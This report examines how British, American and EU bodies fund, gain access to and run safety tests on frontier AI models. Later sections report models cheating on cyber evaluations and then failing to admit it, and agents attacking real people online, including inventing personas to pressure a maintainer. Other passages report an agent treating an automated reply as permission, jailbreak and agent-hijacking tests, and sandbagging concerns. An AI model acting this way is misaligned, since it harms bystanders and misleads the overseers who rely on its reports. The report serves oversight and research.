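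The last condition protects the tests. A company that keeps a record of the questions learns what the government is looking for, and a developer that obtained them could train its next model to do well on them. The centre evaluates Chinese open-weight models, so it has a reason not to send its questions through the developers' own services.

Hiring contractors is quicker than building a data centre, but still slow compared with the pace of model releases. NIST expected to request quotations in the quarter ending in March and possibly award a contract the next quarter.

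It's harder to say how much extra testing the larger British budget buys. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US centre. This may reflect more testing by UK AISI, but developers choose what goes into a system card, and the US centre may have reported problems privately. The two bodies' own counts of their tests don't show anything close to a sixfold gap. But those counts are a poor guide to the depth of testing, because an evaluation can mean an afternoon of benchmarks or weeks of attacks by experts.

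### Other bodies

The European AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. This total is similar to the British one but covers a wider range of work. The AI Office also promotes the use of AI and writes policy, and much of its legal work has no British counterpart. Only some of its staff supervise developers of general-purpose models, and fewer still could test a model themselves.

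Most national institutes are smaller. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year. The Australian government committed A$29.9 million to set up its own. Neither country has many frontier developers to keep up with. The United States has most of the leading ones, but its centre's appropriation is only slightly larger than Canada's annual average.

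### Gifts from developers

Developers also give public bodies in-kind support that does not pass through a budget. In October 2026, alongside the money for UK AISI, the British government announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid allowances for using the companies' models.

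The two developers would nominally contribute twice as much as the taxpayer. This would probably cost them a good deal less than the stated value, since companies normally value credits at the price they charge customers. The phrase "up to" also means that no minimum is guaranteed.

The lab will use the companies' models, not evaluate them, so the gift is less alarming than one of the same size to UK AISI would be. The risk to independence is indirect, because the same government tests both companies' models, including for biological dangers, and relies on their consent to do it. If its biosecurity lab runs on their credits, the government has more to lose from publishing a damaging result or proposing a strict law, and officials will not need a threat to notice this. The lab's scientists may also build their methods around the two companies' products, and when the credits run out the government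 will have to pay full price or start again with other models.

There is a reasonable case for accepting the offer. The lab needs frontier models, and few companies make them. If the government bought £200 million of access instead, the money would go to the same companies and the lab would depend on them just as much. Two donors are safer than one, and the lab also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology. The £100 million of public money should keep the lab open if a donor withdraws. Much depends on the terms, particularly whether the companies can end the credits at will and whether they can see how the lab uses them.

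The case for accepting gifts in kind is weaker for a testing body. UK AISI and the US centre already depend on one such gift, access to unreleased models, and will keep depending on it unless a law requires developers to provide access. A developer that also supplied free computing could influence how thorough the test is. If the computing credits ran out early, the model might look safer than it is.

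A testing body can avoid this by paying for its own computing wherever a developer offers the model for sale. UK AISI can probably afford to, especially after the October increase. The US centre would find it much harder on $10 million a year, and so be more tempted to accept help from the companies whose models it tests.

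## How governments get to test unreleased models

A government can test a model before release if the developer agrees to provide access or the law requires it. The United States and the United Kingdom rely on agreement. In the European Union, the European Commission has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to demand access to general-purpose models and punish developers that refuse. But the EU law is better suited to models already on the market, and the known government tests of unreleased models have happened with the developers' permission.

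### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US centre in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Between those dates, the centre renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders have to piece the terms together from the May announcement (which later disappeared from NIST's website), a slide that NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee in March, and what the companies have disclosed.

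NIST did not explain which models count as the "major new models" in the 2024 memoranda, or how many days before release testers would get access. The window of up to 30 days in Executive Order 14409 came later and is also voluntary. The timing has varied. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access at several stages of development. Before Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 came out, both governments tested successive versions of the classifiers that detect attempts to get round the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a looser arrangement for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The US centre had early access to learn how the system worked, but attacked it only after release. It found two flaws in the released product that could have let a skilled attacker take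 over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

Testers use models with reduced or removed safeguards alongside protected ones to learn how much harm a model could do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Anthropic gave them a range of versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them running, so that they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it against more protected ones. It also gave them descriptions of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores, which show how close an attempt came to being blocked.

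The agreements also waive the developer's terms of service. NIST's slide lists this waiver as permission to jailbreak the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards) and probe them for security problems. An ordinary customer who repeatedly tried to extract weapons advice from a chatbot would probably lose their account and might be in breach of contract.

Government testers share results with the developer in confidence, to improve its safeguards and the testing methods. NIST has not explained who decides whether a result can be made public, or whether a developer can object. Companies have disclosed some of the fixes they made. Anthropic, for example, restructured its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request.

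A developer that declines faces no legal penalty. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the 2024 memoranda were not legally binding, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated in September 2026, still describes companies' participation as voluntary. One reason to take part, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, is that a company cannot test for national security risks on its own, because government institutions hold the expertise.

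A company that refuses might also face political consequences. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House had already banned Anthropic's model from military use when, in spring 2026, it opposed the company's plan to give its Claude Mythos Preview model to another 70 organisations. Neither dispute was about access for testers, but competitors that saw them may not feel entirely free to refuse a request from the Commerce Department.

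### TRAINS and classified testing

In November 2024, the Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), through which the US centre borrows specialists from other agencies. Some coverage in May 2026 presented the taskforce as new, probably because the centre's new agreements drew attention to it.

The centre chairs the taskforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's membership included the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Energy Department's included ten of its national laboratories, among them the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They cover nuclear, radiological, chemical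 and biological dangers, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

The centre holds the agreement with the developer, and experts from the other agencies may join a test or comment on it. They also lend equipment and help write new tests. The centre has separate research agreements for further test material with outside organisations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, some of which give it access to private benchmarks.

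One of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings back to national security agencies for use in their own missions. A developer that signs an agreement with NIST, a civilian measurement agency, is therefore also informing the Pentagon and the NSA about its model, and both have their own uses for a model that can break into networks. There is no public evidence that they have used test results to choose such tools. But NIST has not published any limits that the agreement sets on the recipients, which a developer worried about military use of its models would want to know.

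The agreements allow testing in classified environments, which are computer systems and premises approved for secret material. Some test questions are themselves secret, because asking whether a model can describe a particular step in building a weapon reveals that the step matters. A tester can't type such a question into a company's ordinary service. Either the government runs a copy of the model on its own approved machines, or the company provides one on approved machines where its uncleared staff can't read the exchange. Which option the centre and the developers have chosen isn't public. If the government receives a copy, it too has to protect the model from theft.

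Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models will be tested in classified environments. NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. It gives the centre the lead in unclassified evaluations of national security risks. Another agency would presumably lead the classified ones, and the developer might then receive only the results its staff are cleared to read.

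### What the count of 40 includes

The centre's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 is not a count of pre-release tests. NIST gave the figure, without a breakdown, directly after a sentence covering tests before release, assessments after release and other research.

NIST has published only a handful of these evaluations, including the 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more recent assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The centre needed no agreement to test the Chinese models and owed their developers no confidentiality. The public can therefore read more about how the centre rates some Chinese models than about how it rates most of the American models it tests before release.

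There are decent reasons for secrecy. A report on an unreleased model could disclose a company's plans, and a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it. The centre's Frontier Assessment team writes its reports, briefings and memos for government readers, who may find them useful. But once a model is released, the centre could say that it tested the model, when, and in what general areas, while revealing very little. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the 40 evaluations covered a broad range of the leading models or only a few of them repeatedly.

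### The British memoranda

DSIT's published memoranda with developers contain little about testing, although their publication makes the British arrangements look more open than the American ones. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI to share more technical information, but OpenAI does not promise to provide any model.

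In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The agreement lasts 36 months and is voluntary and not legally binding. It does not define "priority technical access", mention unreleased models or set a deadline for access before launch. UK AISI had already been testing the company's models by then. A separate research agreement, described in UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, added shared data and joint work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

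Only a few lines of the memorandum are about testing. Google DeepMind would also explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments, adapt another to England's school curriculum and give British scientists early access to its research tools. The memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for public contracts. That is a sensible safeguard, but the department responsible for UK AISI still wants a lot from the companies UK AISI tests.

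OpenAI says it gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and models trained to answer requests they would normally refuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met roughly once a week between May and August 2025, while OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes and OpenAI strengthened them in response, which produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

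Unlike UK AISI's testers, a criminal can't read the monitor's reasoning or switch off the account bans, so a successful attack by UK AISI may overstate the danger from an outsider, as OpenAI noted. If testers struggle to get through even with these advantages, that is quite good evidence that the safeguards work.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with both bodies at the same time. The American agreement concentrates on adversarial testing methods, while the British one adds research on how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations.

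### The Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

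Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission enforce these duties. It can first demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this evaluation, it can require access through the developer's interface or to the source code. It can then order the developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and can restrict the model or take it off the market.

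Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Developers can also be fined for refusing access or giving misleading answers, a penalty that American and British testers cannot threaten.

These powers don't clearly cover the period before release, where the voluntary agreements are strongest. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission can ask how a developer assessed a model's risks before launch, but it has no clear right to a copy of the model before then. Developers also don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

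The Commission began in late August 2026 by sending requests for information to more than 30 providers, asking about their security and copyright practices, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. This fits Borak's (2026) report a month earlier, in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, that the AI Office would probably start with problems common to all providers. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law, as Nemko Digital notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. No compelled evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers has become public.

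The AI Office may also have too few staff to do much more. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The whole office had just over 125 staff in 2025.

### Consent or compulsion

The best argument for relying on consent is the kind of help OpenAI and Anthropic gave. A law can make a company hand over a model and its documents, but it can't easily make engineers point out where they think the safeguards are weakest, or quickly build a special version for the testers. A company that expects a fine for each flaw will have its lawyers answer the questions. Consent is also quicker to arrange, as Britain's head start over the Commission showed.

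But the two companies' accounts probably show voluntary testing at its best, since both companies chose what to disclose. A developer can also limit testing by giving access later, providing a more protected version of the model, or sharing fewer documents. Testers who want to be invited back have some reason to avoid embarrassing the developer. And the developers for whom compulsory testing would be most useful are the least likely to agree to voluntary testing, however well it works with willing companies.

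Opponents of mandatory testing have a point about the burden it would impose. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that required tests before release would slow American developers against foreign competitors, and could help large companies use regulation to hold back open-source rivals. But the delay would depend on the law, and a duty to provide a model for two weeks, with no government power to block its release, would cause much less delay than a licensing requirement.

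Governments can require some access by law and still get more by agreement. The same companies work with UK AISI voluntarily and answer to the European Commission by law, and the start of European enforcement has not publicly led any of them to withdraw from the British or American arrangements. A legal minimum, such as a copy of the model for a fixed number of days with a penalty for refusing, would protect testers if a developer changed its mind, and willing companies could still offer more. Some might offer only the minimum, but that risk seems worth taking because the present agreements don't guarantee any access.

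## How a government evaluation is carried out

Once testers have access to a model, they choose a harm to test for, such as the model helping someone break into a company's network, and build scored tasks that stand in for it. They also decide what tools, safeguards and computing budget the model will have. They then try to draw out its best performance, run the tasks repeatedly, score the runs and estimate how uncertain the scores are. Finally, they report their findings to the developer and sometimes to the public. Most of these decisions can change the result, and NIST has written advice on many of them.

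### Five kinds of test

The quickest test is to ask the model several hundred questions and have a program score the answers, a technique UK AISI described in 2024. By late 2025, some models were beating researchers with PhDs on biology and chemistry questions, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But these questions test knowledge, and a person who can recite a procedure may still fail to carry it out in the laboratory, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon.

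Agent tasks test what a model can do when testers give it a computer, some tools and a goal, and leave it to work alone. In cybersecurity, these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which testers hide a string of characters (the "flag") in a vulnerable system and the model succeeds if it finds the string. UK AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. UK AISI had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on which Mythos Preview score is used, and a gap this small is weak evidence that either is more capable.

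A capture-the-flag challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires dozens of steps across many machines. Testers use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether a model can sustain an attack that long. Ranges take months to build, so an institute has only a few, and a model's score may depend on a quirk of one of them.

In novice trials, testers give one group of people an AI model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well each does. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI checked this in a real laboratory. Of the five kinds of evaluation, novice trials come closest to measuring how much harm a model adds to what people could already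 do, which is what governments care about. They are also slow, and the AISI result, published in December 2025, came from models that developers have since replaced.

In the fifth kind, experts attack a model's safeguards and record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. Computer Weekly reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, although UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. This measure is unstable because someone may automate the experts' work. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

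### Conditions, budgets and elicitation

As part of elicitation, testers decide how much computing the model may use. They usually set this limit in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI uses two very different limits, one for each of its two purposes.

To track progress over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that this low limit understates what models can do but keeps the results comparable. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

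In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These estimates have little evidence behind them for the longest tasks. Human experts have done just over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and for the rest the institute uses experts' guesses of how long they would take. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so testers know only that its ability exceeds what the test can measure.

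UK AISI allows models up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges to find out the most they can do. Models were still improving at that limit, so failing a task there doesn't prove that it is beyond them. The institute uses a simple scaffold, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands, which makes comparisons easier but probably lowers scores.

Testers also have to consider that a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. Without a reliable method, testers cannot be sure whether a model that scores poorly lacks the ability or is hiding it.

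### Scoring, and models that cheat

A flag makes scoring simple, since the model has either found it or not. Written answers need a judge, and testers increasingly use another AI model, checking its scores against human ones. A correct flag can still be misleading if the model found it in a way the testers had forbidden or overlooked.

UK AISI looked for cheating in July 2026 by giving five leading models 475 cyber runs each, and all five cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some looked up answers online and others attacked systems unrelated to the task. Asking the models about it afterwards didn't help much, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

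Mythos Preview cheated least, in 7.8% of runs, and GPT-5.4 most, in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimum rates, since the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. More capable models did not cheat more, and the institute attributed the differences largely to how developers had trained the models. For now it combines the monitor with human review. The review takes a lot of time because a single long run can produce a huge amount of text, but without it an institute would sometimes record a successful intrusion when the model had cheated.

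### A worked example: The Last Ones

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the result and repeats the process. It has a standard set of security tools, and when the record of its work grows too long for it to process, the software condenses the earlier part, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. Testers count the steps the model completes, so an unfinished run still gives them some information.

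In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts.

Three successes in ten runs is a rate of 30%, but the model's underlying rate, the one that testers would see over thousands of runs, could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate how different. For *n* runs with an observed success rate *p*, its two ends are

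[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the middle of the interval is 0.356 and each end lies 0.248 away from it, which gives about 11% to 60%. The "95%" means that intervals calculated this way contain the underlying rate in roughly 95% of cases.

| Model and report | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
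|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

These intervals are wide, but even one genuine success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can finish the range, which none had done before. The low end of the interval is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker can try again. At an underlying success rate of 11%, ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the failed attempts went undetected.

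Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the newer one was better at this task. If the two versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. An improvement is more likely given that the newer version also finished the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never finished it. GPT-5.5's published count on The Last Ones also rose, from 2 of 10 in the first report to 3 of 10 in May, but that change is too small to indicate progress.

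It is just as easy to read too much into a run of failures. If a model fails all ten times, the confidence interval still reaches 28%, so even if an evaluation reports that no model could do a task, one might have succeeded on the fifteenth try. More runs would narrow the interval, but slowly. With 30 successes in 100 runs, it would shrink to about 22–40%, and halving that width would take about 400 runs.

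The cheating study had far more runs, and the formula separates the lowest and highest rates quite well, with intervals of about 6–11% for Mythos Preview and 11–18% for GPT-5.4. But 475 runs could mean five attempts at each of 95 tasks. If so, the runs were not independent, because a model that cheats on a task once will probably cheat on it again, and the true intervals would be wider. UK AISI handles the same problem in its time-horizon estimates by resampling whole tasks as well as single runs.

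The largest uncertainty in The Last Ones is how closely its network resembles a real one, and no confidence interval covers it. The range had no defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records a related objection from sceptics that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage, but a few weeks without a catastrophe, with the developer's safeguards switched on, don't show that the ability is harmless.

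### A harder network

UK AISI responded to these doubts by building Zero Energy, a better-protected range with no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two had solved it.

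Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The Wilson intervals for the two success rates are 76–100% and 74–100%, respectively. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen runs are plenty to distinguish a model that always succeeds from one that never does, but far too few to distinguish a model that succeeds 3 times from one that succeeds 6 times.

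The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI can easily afford 100 runs of the newer model, which would cost about $17,000. Small samples in tests like this one are probably due more to time and the labour of checking transcripts than to computing costs.

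The result has serious limits. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start, so they never had to get past the network's outer defences. The institute had switched off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms. The developer's safeguards were also off. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

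Both points can be true, but the configuration error is the more awkward one. In the next version, the institute plans to run separate tests from outside and inside the network, which should show how much the head start mattered. Until then, Zero Energy provides good evidence of what these models can do after a break-in, but little evidence of whether they could break in themselves.

### The US centre's study of DeepSeek

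Reporting is the last step. The US centre could publish its study of DeepSeek's models in detail because it owed the Chinese company no confidentiality.

NIST published the study on 30 September 2025. The centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, a later version of R1 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model outscored the best DeepSeek model on nearly every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

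The security results attracted more attention. In a hijacking test, a model working as a user's agent, for instance by handling email, encounters instructions planted by an attacker. A secure agent carries on with the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a separate test, the centre made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them and the American reference models with 8%.

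The "12 times" finding is less informative than the 94% and 8% figures. A twelvefold ratio could describe a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and a company choosing a model needs to know which. The 94% and 8% figures give both rates, and the gap between them is too large for sampling error to plausibly explain. However, both rates depend on the choice of jailbreak. Because the one used was well known, the 8% rate doesn't show that a model would resist a determined expert.

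NIST stated two limits of the study. The hijacked agents did their damage in a simulation. The centre also ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own machines, so it did not examine DeepSeek's app or what the company does with its users' data.

The presentation was openly political. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the study showed that American AI dominates and why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted. The administration's AI Action Plan had called for such research on Chinese models. The centre also counted how often models repeated what it classed as misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones.

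Eric Hartford, a developer of openly downloadable models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and objected that the study had found no malicious code or backdoors in DeepSeek's models. He was right that a model with weak safeguards is different from a sabotaged one, and Lutnick's remarks blurred the two. But his objection doesn't undermine the measurements. A business that lets an agent read its email has good reason to care whether strangers can redirect the agent, whatever the developer intended. Weak safeguards are also partly a feature of open models in general, because anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away. A study meant to separate the effects of nationality and openness would have compared several Chinese and American open models and reported their results separately from those of closed models.

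Later studies focused more on how far Chinese models lag behind. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models. A joint assessment by UK AISI and the US centre, also in July 2026, found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models on hacking too.

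A lag in months is more useful to a government than a statement about who dominates. Officials can use it to estimate roughly how long they have before anyone can download a model with an ability they have seen in a restricted one. UK AISI's measurements have become more valuable to outsiders since the US centre's own reports stopped in 2026.

### When a test reaches real people

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It gave the models access to the open internet so that they could download tools as an attacker would, and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

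In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and only because someone was vigilant.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. There was no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The institute had allowed internet access from the test environment, so no agent broke out of it.

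The agents were trying to finish the task they had been given. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete the intended way, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that agents also went out of bounds when the task was solvable. The prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. It didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet, according to OpenAI (2026) in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

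The 122 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. One bad run therefore made others more likely, so a rate and confidence interval calculated from 10 runs in 122 would be misleading. The institute says it cannot tell how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the institute's report as fast and thorough, but asked why the institute was running hacking agents on the open internet without live monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The institute largely accepts the criticism, saying it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

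Private testers made comparable mistakes. At Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. A public body has more to lose from such an accident, because developers entrust it with unreleased models whose safeguards have been removed. If one of its tests had damaged a hospital or a foreign ministry, the government would have had to answer for it.

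UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. It ran Zero Energy with internet access turned off.

### Testing for the same behaviour in simulation

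The institute also built new tests from the incident. It recreated the situation in a simulation and tested GPT-6 Astra there before OpenAI released the model, again with the cyber safeguards off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When the testers rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally went ahead with the attack.

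The model often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company whose agents send requests to an unattended inbox could easily create the same problem.

These tests measure a tendency, which is harder to measure than the ability The Last Ones measures. A tendency can change with the wording of a prompt, and the model may behave differently if it notices it is being tested. UK AISI called this the main limitation of the GPT-6 Astra result.

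In a follow-up on Mythos 5 published on 23 October, the institute gave the model a summary of its work up to the attack and let it continue, in some cases after adding that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The added information did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that going ahead would do harm, then justified it by saying that the target was simulated. Anthropic also ran replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13%, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

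The spread between models suggests that training makes a large difference, so developers can probably reduce the behaviour. It also means that a result for one model is weak evidence about the next, so testers have to repeat the work with each release. They now have to do it in closed simulations, for good reason. However, a model that mistakes real people for part of a simulation may also recognise an actual simulation and behave better there than it would outside.

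## How guidelines and standards are written

The US centre turns part of what its testers learn into guidelines. Private standards organisations write the EU's harmonised standards, which take far longer to produce than the US guidelines but carry more legal weight.

### NIST's drafting process

NIST often begins with a request for information, a public notice that lists questions on a subject it may write guidance about. The centre published one on the security of AI agents in January 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, the centre asked about threats particular to agents, ways to measure their security, gaps in existing cybersecurity methods and ways to limit what an agent can reach. The risks it named included a model that does harm without any attacker because it pursues the wrong objective. Anyone could reply until 9 March.

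NIST's staff then write an initial public draft and invite comments, usually for one to three months. After that, they can publish a final text or issue a second draft for comment. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says that federal authors traditionally write a draft before the public comments on it. Since a 2021 presidential order on software security, however, NIST has involved companies earlier.

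The AI Risk Management Framework shows the process working as intended. In a law passed at the start of 2021, Congress told NIST to write the framework. NIST asked for information that July, held a workshop in October and published a short concept paper in December. It released full drafts in March and August 2022 and the final text on 26 January 2023, eighteen months after its request for information. About 240 organisations submitted about 400 sets of comments.

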